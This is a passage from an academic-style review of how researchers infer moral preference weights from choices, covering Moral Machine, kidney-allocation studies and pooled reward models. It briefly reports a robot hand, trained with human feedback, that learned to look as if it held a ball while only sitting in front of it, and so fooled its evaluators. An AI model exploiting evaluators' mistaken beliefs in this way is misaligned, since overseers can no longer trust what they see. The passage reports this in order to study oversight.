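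Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted a simple model and a neural network to about 12.5 million answers to Moral Machine dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The simple model was a weighted sum with logistic noise. It had a weight for each of the twenty types of character and penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally, and it predicted 76.3 per cent of the answers correctly. The neural network, which can combine the same facts in far more complicated ways, predicted 77.4 per cent.

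Although the gap was only 1.1 percentage points, some of the simple model's errors on individual dilemmas were large. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally. Most participants (77.9 per cent) saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7 per cent and the simple model 41.1 per cent, because the simple model's two penalties outweighed the difference in the values it gave a woman and a cat. In another, the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy. Only 11.3 per cent saved the man, while the network predicted 9.7 per cent and the simple model 41.7 per cent.

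Agrawal and colleagues concluded from such cases that participants were responding to the kind of contrast a dilemma presented. They added features for six contrasts: humans against animals, old against young, more against fewer, fat against fit, male against female, and high against low status. The simple model's accuracy rose to 77.1 per cent. The designers of the Moral Machine had built dilemmas around these contrasts but hadn't told the participants.

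Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed the idea into a general procedure and applied it to 15.2 million answers:

1. Fit a simple choice model to the answers.
2. Train a neural network on the same answers with the same inputs.
3. Find the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Read through these dilemmas, group the similar ones and describe what they have in common as a new feature.
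5. Add the feature to the simple model, fit it again and repeat until the two models predict about equally well.
6. Test any surprising features in a new experiment.

Step 3 compares the simple model with the network because the raw answers are noisy. If f is the true frequency in a dilemma, g the simple model's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise, then the average squared gap between the answers and g is the average of (f − g)² plus σ². When researchers pick out the largest of many gaps, they mostly pick out noise. Comparing g with the network's prediction replaces σ² with terms that depend on the network's own errors, which shrink as the data set grows. Agrawal and colleagues admit that it is hard to know when the data set is large enough, and they used the rough rule that the network should predict better than the simple model.

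The simple model's prediction differed most from the recorded answers in a dilemma where the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and the other group was a dog and three cats. According to the records, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill the four people. The simple model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants chose to kill the people, so Agrawal and colleagues disregarded the result as noise. They were probably right to disregard it, although chance alone could hardly produce such a figure from 649 people, and a fault in the records seems more likely. But the network would also fail to predict a real exception if it occurred in only one dilemma.

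The table gives the accuracy at each stage on answers that the researchers had held back from fitting.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights on the twenty character types | 71.9% |
| Plus penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| Plus the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two features | 76.4% |
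| Plus combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The basic inputs give more than 11,000 combinations of three features, which is too many to add at the start. The six contrasts are more complicated than three-feature combinations, since whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on all the characters in it. The researchers therefore needed a way to find the few combinations that mattered.

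They confirmed three of their discoveries in new, preregistered experiments. The first discovery came after the model was given a feature favouring humans over animals, when it made new errors in cases where the only human was a criminal. In the experiment, participants chose to save a criminal rather than a dog from being hit 11 to 28 per cent less often than they chose to save other people rather than a dog.

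The second experiment tested additivity directly. Participants chose between a child and an old person, and then between the same two with an adult added to each side. In a weighted sum, the two adults cancel, so the answers shouldn't change. They mostly stayed the same, except when the child's side was crossing illegally. Participants seemed to excuse a child alone for breaking the law, but not a child with an adult. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted were statistically significant.

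In the third, no signal showed whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Participants treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as about halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but treated a man or a large person almost like someone crossing illegally.

### What the network could not find

The network and the simple model both took as inputs the characters on each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. The network could therefore reveal missing combinations of these facts, but not a fact missing from the inputs. Every feature that Agrawal and colleagues added combines facts they had already recorded.

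In the kidney example, a network trained on only life-years and dependants would learn to predict the judge's choices from 0.2L + 0.7D. It would agree with the simple model on every pair, so there would be no gaps to examine in step 3. Any other method that uses only the recorded inputs would also miss the problem, because omitting waiting time causes no detectable error in the fit.

An upper limit on accuracy doesn't show whether features are missing either. The researchers calculated that predicting the majority answer to every dilemma would be right 80.4 per cent of the time, but this figure is too high because they scored it on the same answers they used to find the majorities. The 3.6-point gap between the models and this limit might come from missing features or might be mostly an artefact. High average accuracy is also poor evidence that the weights are right, because adding the six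 contrasts raised accuracy by only 0.4 points even though it corrected predictions that had been wrong by 40 points.

### Answers that people were not allowed to give

Participants in the Moral Machine had to save one group or the other, so someone who thought a car should ignore sex couldn't say so. In a choice between a man and a woman, each answer saves one and kills the other, so a feature such as "the car ignores sex" has the same value for both answers. The difference between its values is always 0, and by the spanning condition no number of answers can identify its weight.

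Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. One group had to choose which kind of person to save, and 87.7 per cent chose women over men. The other group could also choose to treat women and men equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

Suppose that a single judge answered with these frequencies and that Luce's axiom held, so that adding the third option did not change the ratio between the frequencies of the other two. In the judge's reward function, saving women would then score about 2 points higher than saving men, and equal treatment about 4 points higher than saving women. The forced choice measures the first difference correctly, but someone who used it to program a car would pursue the judge's smaller concern and ignore the larger one.

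Bigman and Gray also checked whether people picked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, the option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose it for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but for lawfulness, 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considered the number of victims and whether it had to swerve, but not personal features such as age and sex.

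Replying to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede that participants in the Moral Machine couldn't state a preference for equality. But they point out that every dilemma involved at least two considerations, so someone who wanted cars to ignore age could ignore it herself and decide on other grounds. If millions had done so, the fitted preference for the young would have disappeared. This is a fair point about people who answer by the rule they want cars to follow, but it doesn't address someone who thinks a car should ignore age and still saves the child when she has to pick.

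They also think wording explains part of the result. "Treat equally" sounds more attractive than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though both describe the same policy. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions in the second study, which used more neutral wording.

In Awad and colleagues' study, 585,531 users set a slider for each of nine considerations after answering the dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most users still favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and legal over illegal pedestrians. The most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences. The slider and dilemma results clearly disagreed only on social status, where people had favoured high-status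 characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own dilemma answers, which may have drawn some users towards that estimate.

Adding a third option also raises the question of what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that ignores sex still has to hit someone. It might stay on course, choose at random or alternate between men and women. Their study presented 102 people with dilemmas about age, sex and social status, with one of these three rules as the third option.

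Participants chose the impartial rule 68 per cent of the time. They chose it more often when it was to stay on course (76 per cent) than when it was to choose at random (67 per cent) or to alternate (61 per cent). Their choices depended more on the feature than on the rule. Ninety per cent chose impartiality between the sexes and 74 per cent between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41 per cent did between a child and an elderly person. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77 per cent chose equal treatment for age. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from spelling out what equal treatment involves. The objection to forced choice is therefore strong for sex and status, but weaker for age, because some preference for saving the young remains when participants can choose impartiality.

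For kidneys, an observer could offer the judge a third answer, such as drawing lots between the two patients. If she would rather draw lots than let dependants decide, her weight of 0.5 on dependants shows only how she chooses when she has to pick one of the patients. A judge may like staying on course for its own sake, so the observer would need to offer more than one impartial option to find out whether she likes it because it is impartial.

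### When the judge believes something the question doesn't say

A feature can affect a judgement even if the question never mentions it. Suppose the observer describes patients only by life-years and dependants, leaving out waiting time so that it won't influence the answers. The judge may assume that a patient has waited two years for each dependant, because that is true of the patients she knows. Her answers then follow 0.2L + 0.7D again, and the observer draws the same false conclusion.

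Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse this problem for people who evaluate AI systems. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong movement.

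In Lang and Forré's model, each option has a list f of actual feature values, and an evaluator who sees the option forms a list b of the values she believes it has. She has fixed weights w, but rates the option by w·b instead of w·f. Lang and Forré first assume that the observer knows f and b, and that the evaluator can state her ratings exactly. The observer then has to find weights that explain her ratings and apply them to the actual features.

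Let u be a change to the weights that affects none of the evaluator's ratings, so that u·b = 0 for the believed features b of every case she has rated. This change alters the true value of an option with actual features f by u·f, and the remaining ambiguity is the set of all such alterations. The ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible option are a linear combination of the believed features of the rated cases. This is the spanning condition again, but with the believed features of the rated cases in place of their actual features. If the observer knows nothing about the weights in advance, the condition is also necessary.

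The weighting an observer infers can depend heavily on what they know about the evaluator's beliefs. For example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code according to security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a security flaw that she misses, and we can suppose that she judges the others correctly. An observer who assumes that she sees everything finds exactly one weighting that fits her ratings. It gives security flaws a weight of 0, because she rated the flawed code as if it were sound. An observer who knows that she missed the flaw realises that her ratings provide no evidence about how she weights flaws. Any weight would fit, including one that favours flaws.

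The second observer can solve the problem by adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw she notices. Her ratings then determine all four weights, even though she still misses the other flaw. If the first observer added the same piece and fitted the weights by least squares, he would give security flaws half their true weight.

The same approach works for the kidney questionnaire. An observer who knows what the judge assumes about waiting time learns only that d + 2t = 0.7. He then describes a patient who has no dependants and has waited ten years. If the judge believes the description, she rates this patient 1 point higher than an otherwise identical patient who has just joined the list, so t is 0.1 and d is 0.5.

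Prior knowledge can replace some of the cases. In another example, Lang and Forré infer how much a child called Alice likes four features of stories, including scariness and moral lessons. This takes four stories, or three if the observer knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa.

An observer will rarely know exactly which features a judge has in mind or what she believes about them, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A model *covers* the true one if, for any weights the judge might have, some weights in the model reproduce both her ratings and the true values of the options. A model can do this with a longer list of features than the true one. For example, the observer may not know whether the judge counts dependants as a single group or distinguishes children from dependent adults. If his model lists the two separately and gets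 her beliefs about both numbers right, it covers both possibilities, because he can add the numbers to get the total.

A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. If the covering model has none, any weights in it that fit the ratings give every option its correct value, even if the observer never learns which features the judge uses. The theorem does not guarantee that these weights are the judge's own.

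Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the long list of features. They would represent the evaluator's beliefs by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. The theory also assumes that values are a weighted sum of features.

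Ratings alone can't show whether the observer is right about what a judge believes. A judge who puts a weight of 0.7 on dependants and none on waiting time gives the same ratings as our judge, who assumes that a patient has waited two years per dependant. To tell the two judges apart, the observer could ask each of them how long she thinks the patient has waited, or put the waiting time in the file.

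## What kidney-allocation studies found about people's weights

Researchers have tested the weighted sum most directly in a task very like the running example. Participants read about two invented patients who need a kidney and choose which should get the only one available. The researchers draw most of the patients' features at random and independently of one another, so the features don't overlap and the differences between patients easily meet the spanning condition. If a participant judged by fixed weights with Bradley–Terry noise, enough answers would reveal those weights. The studies can test whether people judge this way.

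### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In Study One, each patient had four features: decades of life gained, child dependants, past serious crimes, and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. Study Two used five: years of life gained, elderly dependants, years waiting, weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

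Over two weeks, participants took up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each. The same six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and features to make these pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for Study One, of whom 19 gave at least 300 answers, and 82 for Study Two, of whom 52 did. They analysed only the people who met this threshold.

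For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often each participant chose the patient they favoured overall. In Study Two, this figure averaged at least 99 per cent for the three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent for the three pairs that divided the participants. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

These figures slightly overstate how consistent people are. Someone who decided by coin toss would usually choose one patient more often than the other by luck, so after 20 answers she would score 59 per cent on average, not 50.

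Most of the disagreement was between people. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years and has an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years and has none. They also differ in the other three features. Participants chose the first patient in 53 per cent of all answers, but the average participant chose her own favourite 86 per cent of the time. An observer who treated the 53 per cent as one judge's frequency would wrongly conclude that the judge found the two patients almost equal.

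The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people change their answers more often when two patients' totals are close. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and used them to calculate the difference between the totals. On the three divisive pairs, participants with larger differences were more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation may be circular, because the answers used to fit the weights included those to the repeated pairs. When a participant gives different answers to the same pair, those answers move her fitted weights towards a tie on that pair.

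Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the divisive pairs, people took an average of 11 to 14 seconds to give answers that went against their usual choice, and 9 to 10 seconds to give the others.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, avoids the circularity by fitting the weights only to pairs that weren't repeated. It described patients by eight features and analysed 404 people who each gave valid answers in three to five sessions. Participants still changed their answers more often on close decisions. On average, they went against their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

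Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just random noise, because they depend on how difficult a participant finds the pair. That dependence doesn't rule out noise, since Bradley–Terry noise also has more effect on difficult pairs. A judge with fixed weights would show the same pattern.

### Whether the weights themselves move

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether participants changed how they judged by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for an invented judge who always applies the same rule. In Study One, this judge favours the patient with more dependants and breaks ties by comparing the patients' drinking, then crimes, then life gained. The table shows how often two logistic regression models predicted the same choice.

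| The two models come from | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of one participant | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Two sessions of the invented judge | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Two participants, using all their sessions | 79.9% | 77.7% |

Even the invented judge's models differ on about a tenth of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. The real participants' models differ on more pairs, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they judge from session to session.

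However, the invented judge makes no random errors. A judge with fixed weights who did make them would also produce models that disagree more than hers. Suppose our judge, who values a dependant at 2.5 life-years, made such errors, and in one session chose 30 times between patients who differ by five life-years and 30 times between patients who differ by one dependant. An estimate of her rate from those answers would have a standard error of about 2.1, so it could easily be 1 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday even if she hadn't changed her mind. The studies' pairs are more informative because the patients often differ by larger amounts, but each session's answers must also be used to estimate four or five weights.

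The bottom row of the table may make people look more alike than they are, because its models used up to 600 answers per person and so contain less random error than models fitted to one session. The gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is therefore probably wider than the five points shown.

The larger study offers better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues found that the models fitted to two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −0.12). Random error in the models doesn't grow with the time between sessions, so some participants probably did change, unless less consistent participants also left longer gaps.

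They then split the participants at the median by how consistent their answers were and, separately, by how well their session models agreed. The largest groups were the 147 people who were stable on both measures and the 153 who were unstable on both.

People with consistent answers relied on few features, and over the sessions they relied more and more on the one that mattered most to them. They may have settled on what they cared about, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the other features, and their choices alone can't show which. Keswani and colleagues point out that the later answers are the ones to use if people have settled, but the earlier answers are better if they are tired.

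The people who were unstable on both measures seemed to use many features and to keep changing the importance of each. Random answers would produce much the same pattern, because a model fitted to them spreads importance over all eight features and gives a different result each time. Keswani and colleagues report that the total change in importance rose strongly over the sessions in this group, but their measure is a running total of squared changes, which can never fall.

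They also trained a neural network on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training, and the rise was clear for three of the four training sessions. If the noise had been constant, the error rate would have been too, so either these participants' preferences changed or their answers became more random.

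### Choosing questions for a judge who changes

Changes in a person's weights are a particular problem for *active learning*, in which an observer uses earlier answers to choose the next question. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) write that the fitted weights of many of Boerstler's participants varied significantly between sessions. They used simulations to test how such changes affect the choice of questions.

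Keswani and colleagues used simulated judges to compare two active methods of choosing questions with asking about random pairs. Each judge had random weights on 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. One active method asked about the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate of the weights. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair whose answer should give the most information.

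While the judge's weights stayed fixed, both active methods predicted her choices better than random questions did. The researchers then changed her weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. In one version, she dropped every feature except the most important one. When she had five features and changed after 10 questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questions again within about 10 more. When she had ten features and changed after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method did better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes they did worse. The active methods had selected questions to narrow down the old weights, and those questions may provide little information about the new ones.

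The researchers also tested judges who didn't use a weighted sum of the listed features. Some used a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the patient is over 50. For these judges, active learning had little advantage over asking at random, and with few features it was sometimes worse. It also lost much of its advantage when the judge used many features that the observer hadn't listed, but it still worked well if only a few interactions were missing from the model.

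Noise in the answers was less harmful. If the judge's weights stayed the same but her answers contained random errors, the Bayesian method still did better than asking random questions, even with a lot of noise. If she drew slightly different weights for every question, the method did better only when those differences were small.

This partly answers Boerstler and colleagues' worry that people change their answers most on close calls, which are also the most useful pairs for finding a judge's weights. The simulations suggest that active learning can work despite errors on close calls, but is more likely to fail if the judge changes her weights or never used a weighted sum. They don't show how often either of these happens with real people, because the researchers chose the changes.

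### The rules that people describe

Interviews are one way to find out whether people use weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public in the United States, recruited through Prolific, between January and July 2024. They asked participants which features should matter, which of two patients should get a kidney in several comparisons, and why.

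Some of what people described resembles a weighted sum. They said some features mattered more than others, and some gave patients points for each attribute in their favour. But ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other rules that don't give each unit of a feature the same value. For example, some treated dependants as "none or any", so a patient with three children had no stronger claim than a patient with one. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and ignored the size of the differences. People also dropped features to make a decision easier.

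Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. Six were unsure about some of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision.

The interviews show that people find it natural to describe such rules, but they don't show that the rules produced people's choices. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues asked people who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. People who gave consistent answers had the largest gap between the importance they reported and the importance fitted to their choices. Their choices seemed to depend on very few features, but they reported that more had mattered. The difference between more and less consistent participants was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

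### Different descriptions that predict the same choices

A threshold rule and a fixed weight can give nearly the same verdicts. Suppose patients can gain 0, 10 or 20 life-years and have 0, 1 or 2 dependants. A judge counts having dependants as worth 15 life-years, however many there are. An observer models her with a fixed weight of 7.5 life-years per dependant.

The observer's model picks the wrong patient in only two of the 36 pairs of different patients. In both, the choice is between one dependant and ten extra life-years. In three more pairs, the patients gain the same number of life-years, but one has one dependant and the other has two. The judge has no preference between them, so she picks at random. The observer's prediction is then right half the time, which is the best any model could do.

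The two descriptions nevertheless imply different values for a second dependant, which is worth 7.5 life-years under the weight and nothing under the judge's own rule. The weight also depends on the questionnaire. A straight line fitted to her threshold has a slope of 7.5 life-years per dependant if patients can have up to two dependants, but 4.5 if they can have up to three. An observer who ran both questionnaires might mistakenly think she had come to care less about dependants.

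Cousins and colleagues tested whether such rules predict real choices better than weights do. Their rule-based model sums one term per feature that their axioms support. A term can be a threshold, a curve or a straight line, as long as it never switches between rising and falling, and it may depend on one other feature.

Cousins and colleagues used Boerstler's data from 15 participants in Study One and 40 in Study Two, and fitted the models to each person separately. They also used their five simulated judges, which follow rules from the interviews. They fitted each model to 70 per cent of a judge's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also uses judgements collected over two weeks, supports fitting each person separately, since its models of individuals predicted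 better than its models of groups.

| Share of choices predicted correctly | Study One | Study Two | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Rule-based model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The weighted sum and the rule-based model predict real participants' choices almost equally well. The weighted sum is simpler, but its high accuracy is weak evidence that a participant has fixed weights, because it also predicts 85 per cent of the choices of simulated judges who don't use a weighted sum.

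The table also doesn't show that participants use rules. The rule-based model can represent both straight lines and thresholds, so with enough data it should do about as well as the weighted sum whichever participants use. A model closer in form to people's rules can even predict less accurately. The decision tree consists entirely of thresholds, as many of the simulated judges' rules do, but it predicted those judges' choices less well than the weighted sum did.

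Noise makes the models still harder to separate. One simulated judge gives a patient one point each for gaining more life-years than the other patient, having any dependants, and having waited more than six years. She then adds a random error to the difference in points, so she chooses a patient with a one-point lead 84 per cent of the time and each of two tied patients half the time. The rule-based model predicted 76 per cent of her choices and the weighted sum 74 per cent. The fitted terms still recovered the jumps between zero dependants and one and at six years of waiting, which the weights couldn't show.

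### Participant P4

Cousins and colleagues describe one real participant, P4 from Study One, in detail. The rule-based model fitted to P4's answers has several features that a weighted sum can't have:

- The first dependant counts for much more than the second.
- Extra decades of life count only if the patient has no dependants.
- Life gained and drinking have thresholds, which vary with the number of dependants.

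The rule-based model and the weighted sum both show that dependants and drinking matter most to P4 and that past crimes hardly matter. The weighted sum shows nothing else. A decision tree also shows the special role of the first dependant and the condition on life gained, but not that past crimes hardly matter.

On P4's held-out answers, the rule-based model was right 78 per cent of the time, the weighted sum 76 per cent and the tree 70 per cent. The accuracy of the first two varied by four or five points depending on how the researchers divided the data, so a two-point lead is little reason to prefer the more complicated rule-based model, although it may be true.

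Accuracy is a particularly poor test of whether P4 ignores life gained when patients have dependants. The clearest test uses pairs in which both patients have the same number of dependants, at least one, and the same drinking history, but would gain different amounts of life. If P4 ignores crimes and the rule-based model is right, P4 has no preference in these pairs, so any prediction will be right half the time, including the weighted sum's prediction that P4 will choose the patient who would gain more life.

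The difference would appear in how often P4 chose each patient. Only about 5 per cent of pairs with randomly drawn features are of this kind, or about 26 of the 520 in ten full sessions of Study One. An observer could learn more by asking P4 about 100 such pairs. If the rule-based model is right, P4 should choose the patient who would gain more life about 50 times. If P4 gives life gained a fixed positive weight, P4 should choose that patient more often, and the number of choices above 50 would indicate how large the weight is.

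P4 was also harder to predict than most participants in Study One, for whom both models averaged 90 per cent accuracy. One detailed case can show how a weighted sum might misdescribe someone, but it can't show how many people judge the way P4 seems to.

### Language models in the same task

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave similar choices to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with human data, including Boerstler's. The models usually agreed with most people on easy pairs but often disagreed on divisive ones. For example, people generally put a patient's age before drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse. Some models decided by a single feature. Both versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, while people sometimes chose an older patient if the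 younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. When the researchers added a coin toss as a third option, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. When the models had to choose a patient, the best one's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When they could also toss a coin, training made them do so more often, but over 60 per cent of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. A model can therefore learn to match many of people's choices without learning which ones people find too close to decide.

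### Whose judgements these are

Almost all of these participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices online. Boerstler and colleagues recruited mainly in the United States and warn that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. Neither their studies nor the larger one lasted more than a few weeks, so they can't show whether someone's weights would change over a year, or after a relative needed a transplant.

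Keswani and colleagues could use the answers of only 404 of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger study, because the rest failed attention checks or completed too few sessions. People who leave or stop paying attention are probably less consistent than those who remain, so the public may change its answers more often than these studies suggest.

In the three studies of how stable people's answers are, the researchers did not tell participants how old the patients were, so the studies can't separate a preference for life-years from a preference for youth. Someone who wants to favour the young might guess that a patient who would gain 25 years is younger than one who would gain 5. Her fitted weight on life-years would then include some of the weight she gives to youth. The researchers varied the listed features independently, but they could not control what participants assumed about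 age.

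## Judgements pooled from many people

Researchers often have only a few answers from each of many people, so they fit one set of feature weights to all the answers together. Those weights can reproduce the pooled answers without describing how any one of those people weighs the features.

Suppose half of a crowd give a patient 0.6 points per life-year and 0.5 per dependant, so they value a dependant at less than one life-year. The other half give 0.2 points per life-year and 1.5 per dependant, so they value a dependant at 7.5 life-years. Everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An observer asks each person one of three questions and records how often people choose the first patient.

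| First patient's advantage | Second patient's advantage | Life-years camp | Dependants camp | Whole crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 life-years | none | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 dependants | none | 73% | 95% | 84% |
| 5 life-years | 2 dependants | 88% | 12% | 50% |

Weights of about 0.33 per life-year and 0.84 per dependant reproduce the last column exactly. They imply that a dependant is worth 2.5 life-years, so five life-years and two dependants are equally good, but nobody in this crowd thinks so. The pooled weights are also too small, since five life-years are worth 2 points to the average person but only 1.67 under the pooled weights. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can only represent disagreement by shrinking the difference in reward.

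The pooled exchange rate also depends on the size of the advantages in the questions. If the observer asked about four dependants instead of two, 94 per cent of the crowd would choose them over no advantage. That gives a weight of 0.68 per dependant and a rate of about 2.0 life-years, although each person's preferences are the same as before. The dependants camp already chooses two dependants 95 per cent of the time, so its members can choose four only slightly more often, however much more they care about four.

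### Two firm camps or one undecided crowd

An even split between two patients can come from two camps with firm views or from people who all find the choice difficult. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison per person can't always distinguish these cases. In their proof, half the people have a weighting w and the other half have −w, so the two halves weigh every feature in opposite directions. The crowd then splits 50 to 50 on every pair, whatever w is, just as it would if all the weights were zero.

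Both kidney camps count life-years and dependants in a patient's favour, so answers to a more varied questionnaire show some trace of the split. If one patient has five more life-years and two more dependants than the other, 98 per cent of the crowd choose that patient, while the pooled weighting predicts 97 per cent. But an observer has to be very sure of the noise law to infer two camps from such small discrepancies.

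He also can't tell whether the two weightings belong to different people. Everyone might instead use the life-years camp's weights half the time and the dependants camp's weights the other half. If each person answers only once, such a crowd would respond to every possible question exactly as the two fixed camps do.

A second answer from the same people removes this ambiguity. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, score each answer as +1 or −1 and define *persistent disagreement* as the variance, across people, of each person's long-run average answer. It is 0 if everyone is equally undecided and 1 if the crowd consists of two equal camps who never waver. Their Corollary 4.2 gives a simple way to measure it:

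persistent disagreement = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person contradicts herself).

Two people from the kidney crowd disagree half the time when weighing five life-years against two dependants. If the crowd is split into firm camps, a person contradicts herself 21 per cent of the time, so persistent disagreement is 0.58. If everyone wavers, a person also contradicts herself half the time, so persistent disagreement is 0.

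The kidney data from Boerstler and colleagues give a rough estimate of persistent disagreement among real people. On the pair that divided participants 53 to 47, two participants would disagree about half the time. The average participant chose the option she usually preferred 86 per cent of the time, so one participant asked twice would contradict herself at most about a quarter of the time. At least about half of the disagreement between participants is therefore persistent.

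The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know her views. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will seem to have a firm view even if she is undecided. An observer also can't tell from repeated answers who would have preferred not to choose, because someone who tosses a coin each time looks like someone with a weak preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that the observer can find the share of such people by letting them decline to choose, and that measuring everything requires both repeated answers and the option to decline. They tested this only on simulated data.

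### Three options, or several answers

Chidambaram and colleagues instead recommend changing the questionnaire to ask each person to pick one of three options. They rely on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, which applies when the weights vary from person to person and each person's choices have logistic noise. If the options vary enough, one such choice from each of infinitely many people determines the distribution of the weights.

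Suppose patient A would gain 15 life-years and has no dependants, B would gain 10 and has two, and C would gain 5 and has four. The life-years camp ranks them A, B, C, with 2 points between neighbours, and the dependants camp ranks them in reverse. Together, the camps choose A and C 44 per cent of the time each, and B 12 per cent. If everyone followed the pooled weighting, each patient would be chosen a third of the time. The observer can therefore tell from B's small share that the crowd contains opposed weightings, which would not be possible from comparing any two of these patients. But the wavering crowd would also choose B 12 per cent of the time, so the observer still needs repeated answers from each person to find out whether they keep to one weighting.

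Chidambaram and colleagues also say that comparisons of two options fail for any finite number of answers per person. But their proof covers only one answer per person. In their own example, a second comparison is enough to reveal the camps, because people in firm camps tend to give the same answer again.

They sort people into groups with a standard statistical method called expectation–maximisation. It starts with a guess at each group's preferences and uses all of a person's answers to calculate how likely she is to belong to each group. It then refits each group's preferences, counting each person's answers in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. In the kidney crowd, someone who chooses five life-years over two dependants once has an 88 per cent chance of belonging to the life-years group. After three such choices in a row, the chance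 is 99.8 per cent. The observer must choose how many groups to look for, and the method will return that many even if people's weights vary smoothly.

### What a pooled reward measures

Developers of chatbots often fit a single reward to comparisons made by many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what that reward measures when the answers depend on *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that influences people's answers but that the model doesn't receive as an input, such as a person's mood, the standard she was asked to apply or, if the data are anonymous, her identity.

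Their Theorem 3.1 shows that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by *Borda count* if it can give every option any score and its data include every pair equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. A weighted sum of features can't give options arbitrary scores, so its ranking may differ from the Borda ranking, but that ranking is also a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared.

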